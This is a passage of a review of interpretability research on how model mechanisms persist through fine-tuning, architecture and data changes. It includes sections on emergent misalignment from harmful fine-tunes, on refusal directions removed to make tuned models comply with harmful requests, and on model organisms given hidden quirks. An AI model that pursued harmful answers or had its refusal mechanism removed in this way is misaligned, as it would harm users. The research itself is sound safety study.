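Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ends with "Box F contains the". In the base model, Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group seems to collect information about how the list is laid out, another locates the right box's position in the list, a third passes that position on, and the last attends to the object there and copies it to the output.

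They then kept the same 72 heads in three tuned versions of Llama-7B and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Two had been trained on arithmetic, one by updating all its weights and one with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
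| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads scored 1% or less, so the original circuit clearly persisted. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, but the original circuit alone gained only 6 or 7 points. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the circuit search in the two arithmetic-tuned models, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones. The exact count means little because the search ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include. The added heads performed the same functions as the original heads in their groups, so the paper describes tuning as enhancing the mechanism rather than replacing it.

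To find where the improvement arises, the researchers gave Llama-7B and a tuned version the same prompt and copied head outputs from the tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the last group of heads, which carry the answer itself, raised Llama-7B to the tuned model's full accuracy. This does little to locate the improvement, because copying a better answer would raise accuracy wherever in the tuned model the improvement arose. Copying the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially, which is better evidence that tuning had sharpened an intermediate step.

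Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked what happens to a mechanism when tuning appears to remove the ability it supports. They pretrained a small transformer to count how often certain letters occur in a string, mostly the letter *a*, then tuned it to count *b*. In some of the tuning data, *b* always occurred one more time than *a*, so the model could count *a* and add one.

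The model seems to have learned that shortcut. After tuning at a low learning rate, it could no longer report the count of a. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call these neurons a wrapper, a small change on top of a mechanism that is still there. A higher learning rate could alter the underlying computation more deeply.

They tried the same idea on models that write children's stories, which they tuned to stop producing plot twists and then retrained to produce them again. In two of these models, twists had fallen to 12% of stories, the same share as in a control model that had been trained on stories without twists. After 30 steps of retraining, twists appeared in 56% and 44% of the two models' stories and in 31% of the control's. Nearly all of the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests very small samples,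 but the gap was wider after 300 steps (69% and 81% against 44%). A large tuned model that does not show a behaviour may therefore still contain the mechanism for it.

Work on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, supported the same conclusion. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result that autoencoders trained on a base model can also reconstruct the activations of its chat version. In the 2024 work, the transfer succeeded for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model but failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during tuning. The autoencoders also failed on a small share of tokens, which had extremely large activations and were mostly at the start of a text.

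### Knowledge stays in place and refusal moves

Du and colleagues compared models more broadly, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their tuned versions. To locate factual knowledge, they took pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France" and copied the residual stream from the true statement into the false one, one layer and one token at a time. This gave a map of where copying makes the model answer "TRUE". On seven sets of statements, the maps for Llama's base and instruct models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998.

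These figures somewhat overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the two maps probably share many zeros. At individual locations, the strength still differed by as much as half the scale. Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned one, but copying in the other direction often failed, so tuning had added representations that the base model couldn't use.

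The direction in activation space that separates true from false statements hardly changed after tuning. On all six test sets, a classifier built from the base model's direction scored within four percentage points of one built from the tuned model's. The results for refusal were very different. Du and colleagues extracted a direction from each model by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests, then added it to make a model refuse or removed it to make the model comply. The table shows how often two tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B refused after these interventions.

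| Source of the direction | Harmless requests, direction added (SFT / instruct) | Harmful requests, direction removed (SFT / instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1% / 0% | 99% / 98% |
| Base model | 85% / 8% | 99% / 95% |
| SFT model | 100% / 98% | 79% / 36% |
| Instruct model | Not tested / 100% | Not tested / 1% |

The base model's direction has almost no effect on the instruct model, but it makes the SFT model refuse most harmless requests, so transfer is better described as "limited" than as absent. Different developers made the SFT and instruct models from the same base, so the two are not successive stages of training. Their directions still work in much the same way when added to the instruct model.

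Part of the difference between base and tuned models may come from competence. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly reflect that a request is harmful and have little connection to refusing. Du and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which adjust how confident a model is without changing which token it prefers. Base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons don't explain why tuned models differ in confidence.

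A representation can also persist while the model stops using it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared how well six base models and their tuned versions judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes could tell the two kinds of text apart well, but the models did not distinguish them in their answers, and on average tuning made the answers worse. Tuning improved answers about negated statements. Probes could read the truth of these statements almost perfectly from every model's activations, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until they were tuned.

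Where the answers changed, the cause was sometimes far from the output. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the change in authorship judgements to weights in the early layers. A researcher who examined only the heads that produce the answer could miss this cause.

### Following a mechanism through the tuning stages

Models with public checkpoints after each training stage allow a finer comparison. Ai2's OLMo 2 is a common choice because, as *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) points out, its SFT model was trained from the base model and its DPO model from the SFT model. Tulu 3 provides a similar sequence that starts from Llama 3.1 8B and ends with RL.

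Gupta and colleagues used both chains to trace the attention heads behind caving. In three tuned models, they reset eight heads to the outputs they had without the cue, which reversed 69 to 92% of the changed answers across four kinds of cue. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. They then copied the base model's query and output weights for the original eight heads into a tuned model, and it caved about as often as before. If tuning had built the behaviour into those weights, the swap should have removed much of the caving.

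Very little tuning is enough to activate the heads in chat format. After training on about 200 general assistant examples, none with cues, the Llama base model gave in to cues at least as often as the Tulu SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. The final RL stage strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 tests.

The researchers swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after RL. This moved each checkpoint's response to a suggested answer 61 to 73% of the way to the other's. In Tulu, some random sets of six layers initially had just as large an effect, which broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. Those sets included the layer with the main head that writes the cued answer. New random sets that excluded that layer all moved the response by less than 30%.

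In the same study, tuning is confounded with size. RL strengthened the effect of cues in Tulu's 8B model but had no measurable effect on it at 70B. The 70B update altered the weights 45 times less than the 8B update, so the result is little evidence about size. Someone who compared only the finished models would miss this and might infer that large models resist the change. The tuning recipe also matters at a fixed size. Meta's instruct model and Tulu's final model came from the same 8B base, but on questions both could answer, a cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 0.15 to 0.16 less in Meta's model.

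Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tuned the same starting checkpoint in nine ways to rely more on evidence in the prompt. The two methods with clear gains, SFT on conflicting evidence and DPO, largely used the attention heads that the starting model already used. Before tuning, they had estimated a direction linked to this ability. Subtracting it suppressed both gains, but adding it to the starting model recovered only 35% of DPO's gain at a strength that passed their checks for side effects. The existing mechanism therefore appears necessary for most of the gain, but strengthening it is not enough to reproduce the gain.

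Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that components located in a model's current weights are a poor guide to which weights to update, because training keeps changing the model. This is compatible with the finding that the same heads remain in use. In the caving study, the heads were the same before and after tuning, but their own query and output weights did not account for the change in behaviour.

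A probe can also go out of date as the model changes. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied how OLMo 2 7B tracks which item belongs to which name. During tuning, a probe fitted once and left unchanged gave different results from one refitted at each checkpoint. A fall in the unchanged probe's accuracy might mean only that the information has moved to another direction.

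### Three harmful fine-tunes that share heads

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

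For each fine-tune, they found the average difference between its activations on harmful and acceptable answers. They then copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tune into the starting model, and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the activations in the harmful direction. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three fine-tunes. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three lists would be less than one in a thousand.

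Next, they let the fine-tunes answer freely while resetting each one's top five heads to the starting model's outputs.

| Training data | Harmful answers, no change | Top five heads reset | Random heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter, though much less in the medical model, where resetting random heads also had some effect. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

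To test whether heads in the same location do the same thing, Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another. They measured how strongly the receiving model then preferred a fixed harmful answer to a fixed acceptable one. A score of 0 means the transplant did no better than the starting model's outputs, and 1 means it worked as well as the receiving model's own heads. Average scores for the six transplants ranged from 0.59 (medical into finance) to 1.19 (sports into medical). The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least for these fixed answers, which all came from the medical fine-tune.

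All three models inherited their heads from one pretraining run, so their agreement doesn't amount to three independent confirmations. They also shared a learning rate, LoRA settings and an optimiser seed, and each run lasted fewer than 400 updates. If heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 already affected the tone or content of advice in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, any of the fine-tunes could easily fit its data by adjusting their output. The result supports the claim that fine-tuning on different harmful data can make use of the same existing heads. It doesn't show that another pretrained model would use similar heads, or even that Qwen2.5-3B would if Alibaba retrained it with a new seed.

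The transplant also depends on the shared starting point. The receiving model can use another fine-tune's output because both still represent information in nearly the same directions. Two independently trained models could run the same algorithm and still fail this test because their directions differ. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their design can't show that a mechanism recurs across architectures or training seeds.

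### Equal behaviour, different visibility

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given an odd or harmful behaviour, often to test whether interpretability techniques can uncover it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

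The researchers used seven training methods. In three, they trained a finished model on one type of data: example conversations, documents that embed the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers (DPO). In three more, they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data. In the last, they built the quirk into OLMo's original DPO stage. They adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points.

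Then they applied four techniques. One trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Another steers the model using the average difference between its activations and those of the starting model. The other two translate activations into words.

Despite the matched behaviour, some models were far easier to read than others. The ranking of training methods differed between quirks, and often between OLMo and Gemma. The most consistent pattern was that quirks from the integrated DPO stage were among the hardest to detect. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. With the question-answering technique, it clearly lowered accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

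The researchers also trained 96 student models on the outputs of models with a quirk. Each student began from whichever of the two starting models its teacher had not used. The question-answering technique identified the quirk 16% of the time in students of trained models, compared with 41% in models trained directly. Developers distil many of their small models, so this result is another reason to be careful when comparing small models with larger ones.

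Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences, though the evidence is limited. Three orderings of the training data gave similar scores, but only for the cake quirk. The techniques seldom detected that quirk in any model, so its scores were near zero and had little room to vary. The paper attributes the difference between OLMo and Gemma to architecture, but the two models also differ in pretraining data and tuning.

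None of the four techniques identifies a circuit, so a quirk could be more visible in one model than in another even if both produce it with corresponding attention heads. The study does rule out the common assumption that two models matched on behaviour will also match on an internal measurement.

### A small base model against a large tuned one

Suppose a mechanism scores 0.8 in a small base model and 0.3 in a large tuned one. If it scores 0.75 in the large base model, nearly all of the drop came with tuning. If it scores 0.35 there, nearly all of the drop came with size, or with something else the developer changed along with size. Measuring the small tuned model as well shows whether tuning has a similar effect at both sizes. These comparisons require no new training if the developer has released all four models.

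All four models need prompts they can handle, so it is safest to test each one in both plain text and chat format and report both sets of results.

The two tuned models may still have been tuned differently, as Qwen3's small and large models were. A researcher who has both base models could tune them on the same few hundred general examples, since about 200 were enough to activate the caving heads in chat format. This would rule out unfamiliarity with the chat format as an explanation, though it would not reproduce a commercial model's full tuning.

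The differences between Meta's and Tulu's versions of a single base model, and between the same quirks in OLMo and Gemma, suggest that an effect of tuning estimated in one family could easily be wrong in size or even in sign if used to correct a comparison in another.

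## Experiments that change only the architecture or only the data

A base model and its tuned version share one pretraining run, so comparing them can't show what a different architecture or corpus would have produced. To learn that, researchers have to train new models and change one thing at a time. The best-studied case is the attention sink, in which a head puts much of its attention on the first token whatever the text is about. Sinks occur in nearly every released language model, but several groups have trained models that mostly lack them by changing one design choice.

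### Why heads need somewhere to put spare attention

A head turns its match scores into attention weights with the softmax function,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how well the key at position $j$ matches the query at position $i$. The weights always add up to 1. An induction head has nothing to copy when the text contains no repetition, but it still has to attend somewhere. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can see it. Its value vector is also unusually small, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream.

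*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as a sink if its attention to the first token, averaged over 64-token texts, exceeds 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly would average about 0.07. By this measure, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 99% of those in Llama 3 8B are sinks. Sinks also appeared in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and most remained when the text was a string of random tokens. Tuning for chat changed the share of heads that were sinks by at most nine percentage points. Sinks tended to become more common with model size only in the Pythia family.

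### One change at a time in small models

Gu and colleagues then trained small Llama-style models, with 10 layers of 8 attention heads each and about 60 million parameters outside the embeddings, on a 5-billion-token sample of the Pile. They varied the optimisation settings, the data, the loss and the architecture in turn.

| Change from the default model | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|
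| None | 18.2% |
| No position encoding | 20.4% |
| Learned position encoding | 33.1% |
| Normalisation after each block instead of before it | 13.5% |
| Weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 41.1% |
| Random first token in every training sequence | 27.0% |
| An extra learned key in each head, with a value of zero | 0.0% |
| Sigmoid attention, weights forced to add up to 1 | 30.2% |
| Sigmoid attention, weights free to add up to anything | 0.4% |

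The last two rows isolate the cause most clearly. Sigmoid attention passes each match score separately through a function that returns a number between 0 and 1. When the researchers rescaled those numbers to add up to 1, sinks were more common than in the default model. Without the rescaling, sinks almost disappeared, and the model predicted text slightly better than the default model. A head in the model without rescaling can give every token a weight near zero, so it has no leftover weight to put on a sink.

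The extra key moved the sink instead of removing it. About 73% of heads directed their spare attention to the new key, which contributes nothing to the output. Changing the data or the loss could also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues randomised the first two tokens of every training sequence, the sink moved mostly to the second token. When they stopped training the model to predict the first few tokens, the sink appeared among those tokens.

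Even when an experiment changes only one variable, a feature can be missing because the model trained badly. With a weight decay of 5, only 0.01% of heads were sinks, but the validation loss was 5.24 instead of 3.73. The sigmoid attention result is convincing because the sinks disappeared without a comparable rise in loss.

Gu and colleagues repeated the attention comparison at 1 billion parameters, where 45.1% of heads were sinks with softmax and 2.5% with unnormalised sigmoid attention. Between the two sizes, the share rose by 27 percentage points with softmax and by 2 with sigmoid. If the other training settings were comparable, the effect of size on sinks depends heavily on the attention design, and the claim that sinks become more common with scale should be limited to softmax models.

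### A gate that makes most sinks unnecessary

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested a smaller change for Alibaba's Qwen team. They kept softmax and multiplied each head's output $Y$ by a gate,

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta),$$

where $X$ is the normalised residual stream at the current position, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A head whose gate is close to 0 adds almost nothing, wherever it attends.

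The main experiment used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active on each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar gates in ordinary 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of a different corpus. The two columns measure different things, so the similar baselines are a coincidence.

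| Gate | Attention on the first token (Qiu and colleagues) | Heads with a sink (Sun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Separate gate for each dimension of each head | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| Fixed gate that ignores the text | 36.4% | 42.2% |

The gate has to differ between heads, respond to the text, and be able to close. When Qiu and colleagues restricted it to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token still received 45.1% of attention. Extra parameters can't explain the effect, because one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters to a 15-billion-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues' figures show attention to the first token falling by about a third when heads share a gate, although they write that sharing does not reduce it.

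Sun and colleagues also found that sinks depend on settings that often differ between released models. Doubling the training text raised the share of sink heads from 46% to 63%, and the share ranged from 19% to 52% across five learning rates. Shrinking each head from 128 dimensions to 8 reduced the share to 4% but made the model's predictions worse. The share fell to 13%, with no loss in performance, when the researchers stopped training on predictions within the first 1,024 positions of each text.

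Some of these settings vary with model size in Pythia, where Gu and colleagues saw sinks increase. Most of the larger Pythia models have bigger heads, but in Sun and colleagues' tests, increasing the head size from 64 to 128 dimensions raised the share by only 2 to 8 points. The larger models also have lower learning rates, which should reduce sinks. Neither setting explains much of the increase in Pythia.

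### How a near-universal feature can depend on one choice

GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Llama and Mistral models differ in their data, tokenizers, position encodings and size, but all use softmax attention without a gate. Neither finding attention sinks in more such models nor running a regression across them can show that sinks depend on this shared feature. Researchers found the dependence only when they trained a model without it.

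Two features that occur together in released models can still be separable. In these models, the first token usually acts as an attention sink and has a few extremely large activations. Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation step to each block, which cut the largest activations from about 3,800 to 520 but left the share of sink heads at 45%. A researcher who had studied only released models might reasonably have concluded that sinks require the large activations.

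Even among models that have sinks, the circuits that produce them differ. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sinks to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP block's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key weights. Sinks also appear in models without the bias, in models without MLP blocks, and in models without position encodings. On Trott's axes, sinks therefore persist in function across these models but not in relation.

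The exceptions now appear in released models. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), Qwen3-Next uses gated attention. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) examines a production model whose softmax has an extra learned term, so the weights on real tokens can add to less than 1. The model's full-attention layers put 34% of their attention on this term. A search for heads that attend to the first token would miss that attention, although it probably serves the same purpose.

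Removing one kind of sink can also make another more common. In the image models studied in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), gating removed sinks that let an attention head do nothing but led to many more sinks that spread shared information to other positions.

### Similar predictions from three architectures

A language model does not need softmax attention. Mamba and RWKV models, for example, have no ordinary attention heads. They are recurrent, meaning that each layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called its state, and updates it at every token.

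In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 models, which they call the Parc models, six for each of three architectures: Pythia (160 million parameters), Mamba (130 million) and RWKV (169 million). All 18 use the same tokenizer and trained on OpenWebText. For each of the six seeds, the three architectures received the same sequences at the same steps, which controls for the text and its order.

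The researchers compared the log-probabilities that models assigned to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. From training step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from any two models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even if their architectures differed. All three architectures also went through similar phases, in which predictions first followed how common each word is, then increasingly how often it comes after the preceding one to four words.

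This is strong evidence that the three designs behave alike early in training, but it does not show that they share circuits. Step 80 is only 42 million tokens into training. For batches of this size, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads begin to form in transformers around step 780. The models therefore agreed closely when the transformer probably had not yet formed induction heads, its best-known circuit. The test also used isolated sentences, which give an induction head little to copy, so a difference in induction heads might hardly affect the correlation.

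Each Parc model trained for 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, which is 0.7% of Pythia's 300 billion. The original Pythia models had seen that many tokens by step 1,000, and their function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. If the architectures differ in how they learn tasks from examples, the Parc runs are probably too short to show it. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that larger models or other architectures could develop differently.

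The same paper's evidence on size comes from existing models. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2-style models, the larger one went through them later.

### Features and an induction circuit in Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the internals of the original Pythia-160M with those of a public 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, which removes the largest differences in data. The match is looser than in the Parc models, because sharing a corpus does not guarantee the same order or amount of text.

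They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer of each model. For each feature in Pythia, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens. To see how high this correlation could reasonably be, they repeated the search in two easier cases.

| What the researchers compared Pythia's features with | Average best correlation |
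|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Features of the same Pythia model, from retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 appears even when the model is the same, because retraining the autoencoder changes the features it finds. Changing the seed lowers the score by another 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only 0.02 more. Without the two comparisons, 0.74 would suggest that the architectures differ considerably.

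That last figure may be slightly too small. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search in Mamba had twice as many candidate features, which tends to produce better matches. The average also combines very different features. Those with near-perfect matches mostly respond to individual tokens, while features for more complex patterns often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The result is strongest for features that any model of English text would need.

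The researchers also used activation patching along particular paths to find Mamba's induction circuit. If a text contains "Mrs Potter said" and later "Mrs" again, a transformer stores the first "Mrs" at the position of "Potter". Mamba instead combines "Mrs" and "Potter" at the position of "said", using a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. It writes the pair into its state there, mainly in layer 17, and retrieves it at the second "Mrs".

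Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the transformer and Mamba use the same induction algorithm, except that Mamba stores the information one token later. They acknowledge that they did not measure the similarity of the circuits quantitatively. The claim seems right at the level of the algorithm, but Mamba uses a convolution and a recurrent state in place of the transformer's two attention heads. If the mechanism is defined as a pair of attention heads, it is absent from Mamba.

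### Matched pairs without a circuit study

The claim that GQA concentrates circuits in Qwen2.5 still needs a test on matched models. Besides Google's pair, Qiu and colleagues trained two 15-billion-parameter models with 32 query heads and either 4 or 8 sets of keys and values. The model with 8 sets had slightly lower perplexity, 5.98 against 6.03. Both teams reported only performance, and there seems to be no published study of circuits in two matched models, one with MHA and one with GQA.

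The same gap affects claims about other attention designs. *Through the Bottleneck* reports that its model's induction heads cluster in one layer and attributes this to the compression of keys and values. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison with older results from other models. Training the same model without the compression, with several seeds, would test it.

At a larger scale, Ai2 has released a nearly matched pair. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that follows the design of Olmo 3 7B but replaces three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer. Merrill, Li and colleagues call the comparison "largely clean". The remaining differences include 30 heads instead of 32, smaller queries and keys, and 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion. Later in training, the hybrid also had a doubled batch size and a different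 data mixture, and the released version drops the position encoding. The checkpoints from the end of the main pretraining stage are therefore better to compare.

The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. A circuit researcher could compare the two models after equal amounts of text, when their abilities differ, or at equal ability, when the hybrid has seen less text. Making both comparisons would show which differences between their circuits depend on how the models are matched. Merrill and colleagues report performance and theory, but no one appears to have studied the pair's circuits.

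Researchers have begun to study circuits in hybrid models, but the models they compare are less closely matched. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0, which use different recurrent layers. The models had to look up a word in a short list of pairs. In both families, recurrent layers built the query that an attention layer used to find the answer.

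Removing the recurrent block just before that attention layer reduced accuracy to 13% in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model but left it at 100% in the 9-billion one. In the larger model, the removal still cut the attention layer's focus on the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers recovered the answer. Zeng and colleagues found this work spread over more blocks in larger Qwen3.5 models, but a size trend within one commercial family has the usual confounders.

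### Many corpora at many sizes

Ai2 has already trained the models needed for a large factorial experiment on data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 corpora with 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds, for 1,050 models. Some corpora differ in one known respect, such as whether they include code or Reddit posts. Others mix two sources in different proportions. A researcher could use the models to test whether removing code from the training text weakens induction heads, and whether the result is the same at every size.

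No interpretability study seems to have used the suite this way. It would work better for comparing corpora at one size than for comparing sizes, because every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so training used 400 million tokens for the smallest model and 100 billion for the largest. If function-vector heads need 34 billion tokens, as in Pythia, every model below 340 million parameters stopped training too early to develop them, whatever its corpus.

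Below 1 billion parameters, the runs with the second and third seeds stopped after a quarter of the planned computation. At 1 billion, all three runs finished for every corpus, which gives 75 complete runs for measuring how much a mechanism varies between seeds and between corpora.

A researcher can make a narrower comparison by rerunning part of one model's training. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to start from a saved checkpoint, edit the next batches of text, repeat the training and compare the result with the original model. The two runs share their starting weights and all the unedited text. The procedure was designed for studying behaviour, but it would work equally well for circuits. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports similar interventions on the training text that contributes to induction heads in small Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter model, these interventions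 changed the strength of the induction heads, but the same heads kept copying and no other heads took over the role.

The effect of a data change can depend on how long training continues. Fittschen and colleagues first trained some models on natural language before the main run. These models had 45% lower perplexity than models that started from random weights after 10 million words of the main run, but only 1% lower after 300 million. Transplanting only the induction circuit into a randomly initialized model recovered about 80% of the advantage at 30 million words, so most of the early advantage came from a mechanism that the other models later learned. Researchers who ran only a short experiment could have mistaken this advantage for a lasting one.

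### From small experiments to large models

Most of these experiments used models with at most 1 billion parameters. Applying their results to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters assumes that the effect of a design choice also persists with scale.

Gated attention has the best evidence that its effect carries over to larger models. It greatly reduced attention sinks in 7-billion-parameter models and in 15-billion-parameter mixtures of experts, which came from different laboratories and were trained on different data. Qiu and colleagues also report no sinks in a gated 1.7-billion-parameter model after 3.5 trillion tokens. The evidence on unnormalised sigmoid attention covers only models with up to 1 billion parameters.

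DataDecide gives a rough idea of how often small experiments mislead about performance. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked the corpora using 150-million-parameter models, about 80% of the pairwise comparisons agreed with the results at 1 billion parameters. Some of the reversals probably reflect noise, since scores for identical 1-billion-parameter runs could have a standard deviation of up to two points. But the two model sizes differ by less than a factor of seven, and there is no comparable figure for mechanisms across any range of sizes.

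## An in-context learning circuit tested across families, sizes and tuning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, by Andrew Gao and William Gao, applies most of these designs to a single mechanism. It traces how a language model learns labels from examples in its prompt, then looks for the same circuit in three model families, four sizes of Qwen3, a tuned model, training checkpoints and small transformers trained from scratch.

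In the basic task, the prompt lists short sentences from two classes, such as complaints and compliments. An arrow and an arbitrary label follow each sentence, "foo" for one class and "bar" for the other, except that the last label is missing and the model has to supply it. Pretraining can't have taught the model which label goes with which class, so it has to work out the answer from the examples. Gao and Gao score each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one.

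### How the circuit looks up a label

In Qwen3-4B, the base model they studied most closely, the lookup has four steps:

1. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers attend from each label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the residual stream at the label. Each label's position then holds both a label and a class.
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads compute the class of the new sentence.
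3. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels to the end of the prompt.
4. Heads and MLP blocks in the last six layers turn most of what the readers copied into logits.

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) had already outlined a circuit in which later heads read task information stored at the labels. Gao and Gao add that heads read the class and the label through different parts of attention. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, while a different sentence of the same class changed almost nothing. Copying only the keys and values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 from the changed prompt reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. In the eight sharpest readers, the effect came through the keys, which determine where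 a head attends. When the two labels were swapped instead, the effect came through the values, which determine what the head copies.

A gate controls whether the readers look anything up. Suppose a prompt has $N$ labels, $n$ of which have the matching class. If a matching label gets a match score of $L$, a non-matching label gets 0 and the first token gets $s$, the share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels is

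$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + c + e^{s}},$$

where $c$ covers all the other tokens. The first token is the attention sink, so a high $s$ leaves little attention for the labels. Sixteen heads in early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. If one has, a direction in the residual stream at the end of the prompt lowers $s$ relative to $L$, and the readers attend to the labels. With one example per class, the model gives the right label about 20% of the time. With two, it does so 60 to 80% of the time.

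About two dozen brake heads lower the logit of the most recent label. Removing 24 of them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

No single reader head has much effect. Removing the most important one caused a drop of 0.09 nats, while removing twenty together caused a drop of 0.74, and removing twenty random heads from the same layers caused none. Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited output of each head. No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so it takes at least seven heads to produce a margin of 1.3 nats.

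The formula for $m$ fits a narrower range of prompts than they expected. They estimated its constants for each head from prompts with twelve examples, and the constants predicted attention well when each class had only one example. For prompts with eighteen examples, the median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, above the limit of 0.07 they had set. Each head seems to give the matching labels a nearly fixed total share of attention, so extra labels divide that share instead of adding to it. Comparisons of these constants between models should therefore use the same number of examples.

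### Forced parts and trained parts

Gao and Gao separate the parts of the circuit that follow from how attention works from those that depend on training. For example, a softmax head with nothing to read still has to attend somewhere, and a class stored at a label can affect where a later head attends, but only through that label's key. They expect the parts that follow from attention to appear in every transformer that does the task, and would count their account as falsified if a fourth model lacked them. They expect the trained parts to vary, including which heads do each job, how many there are, which layers they are in and how strong the gate is.

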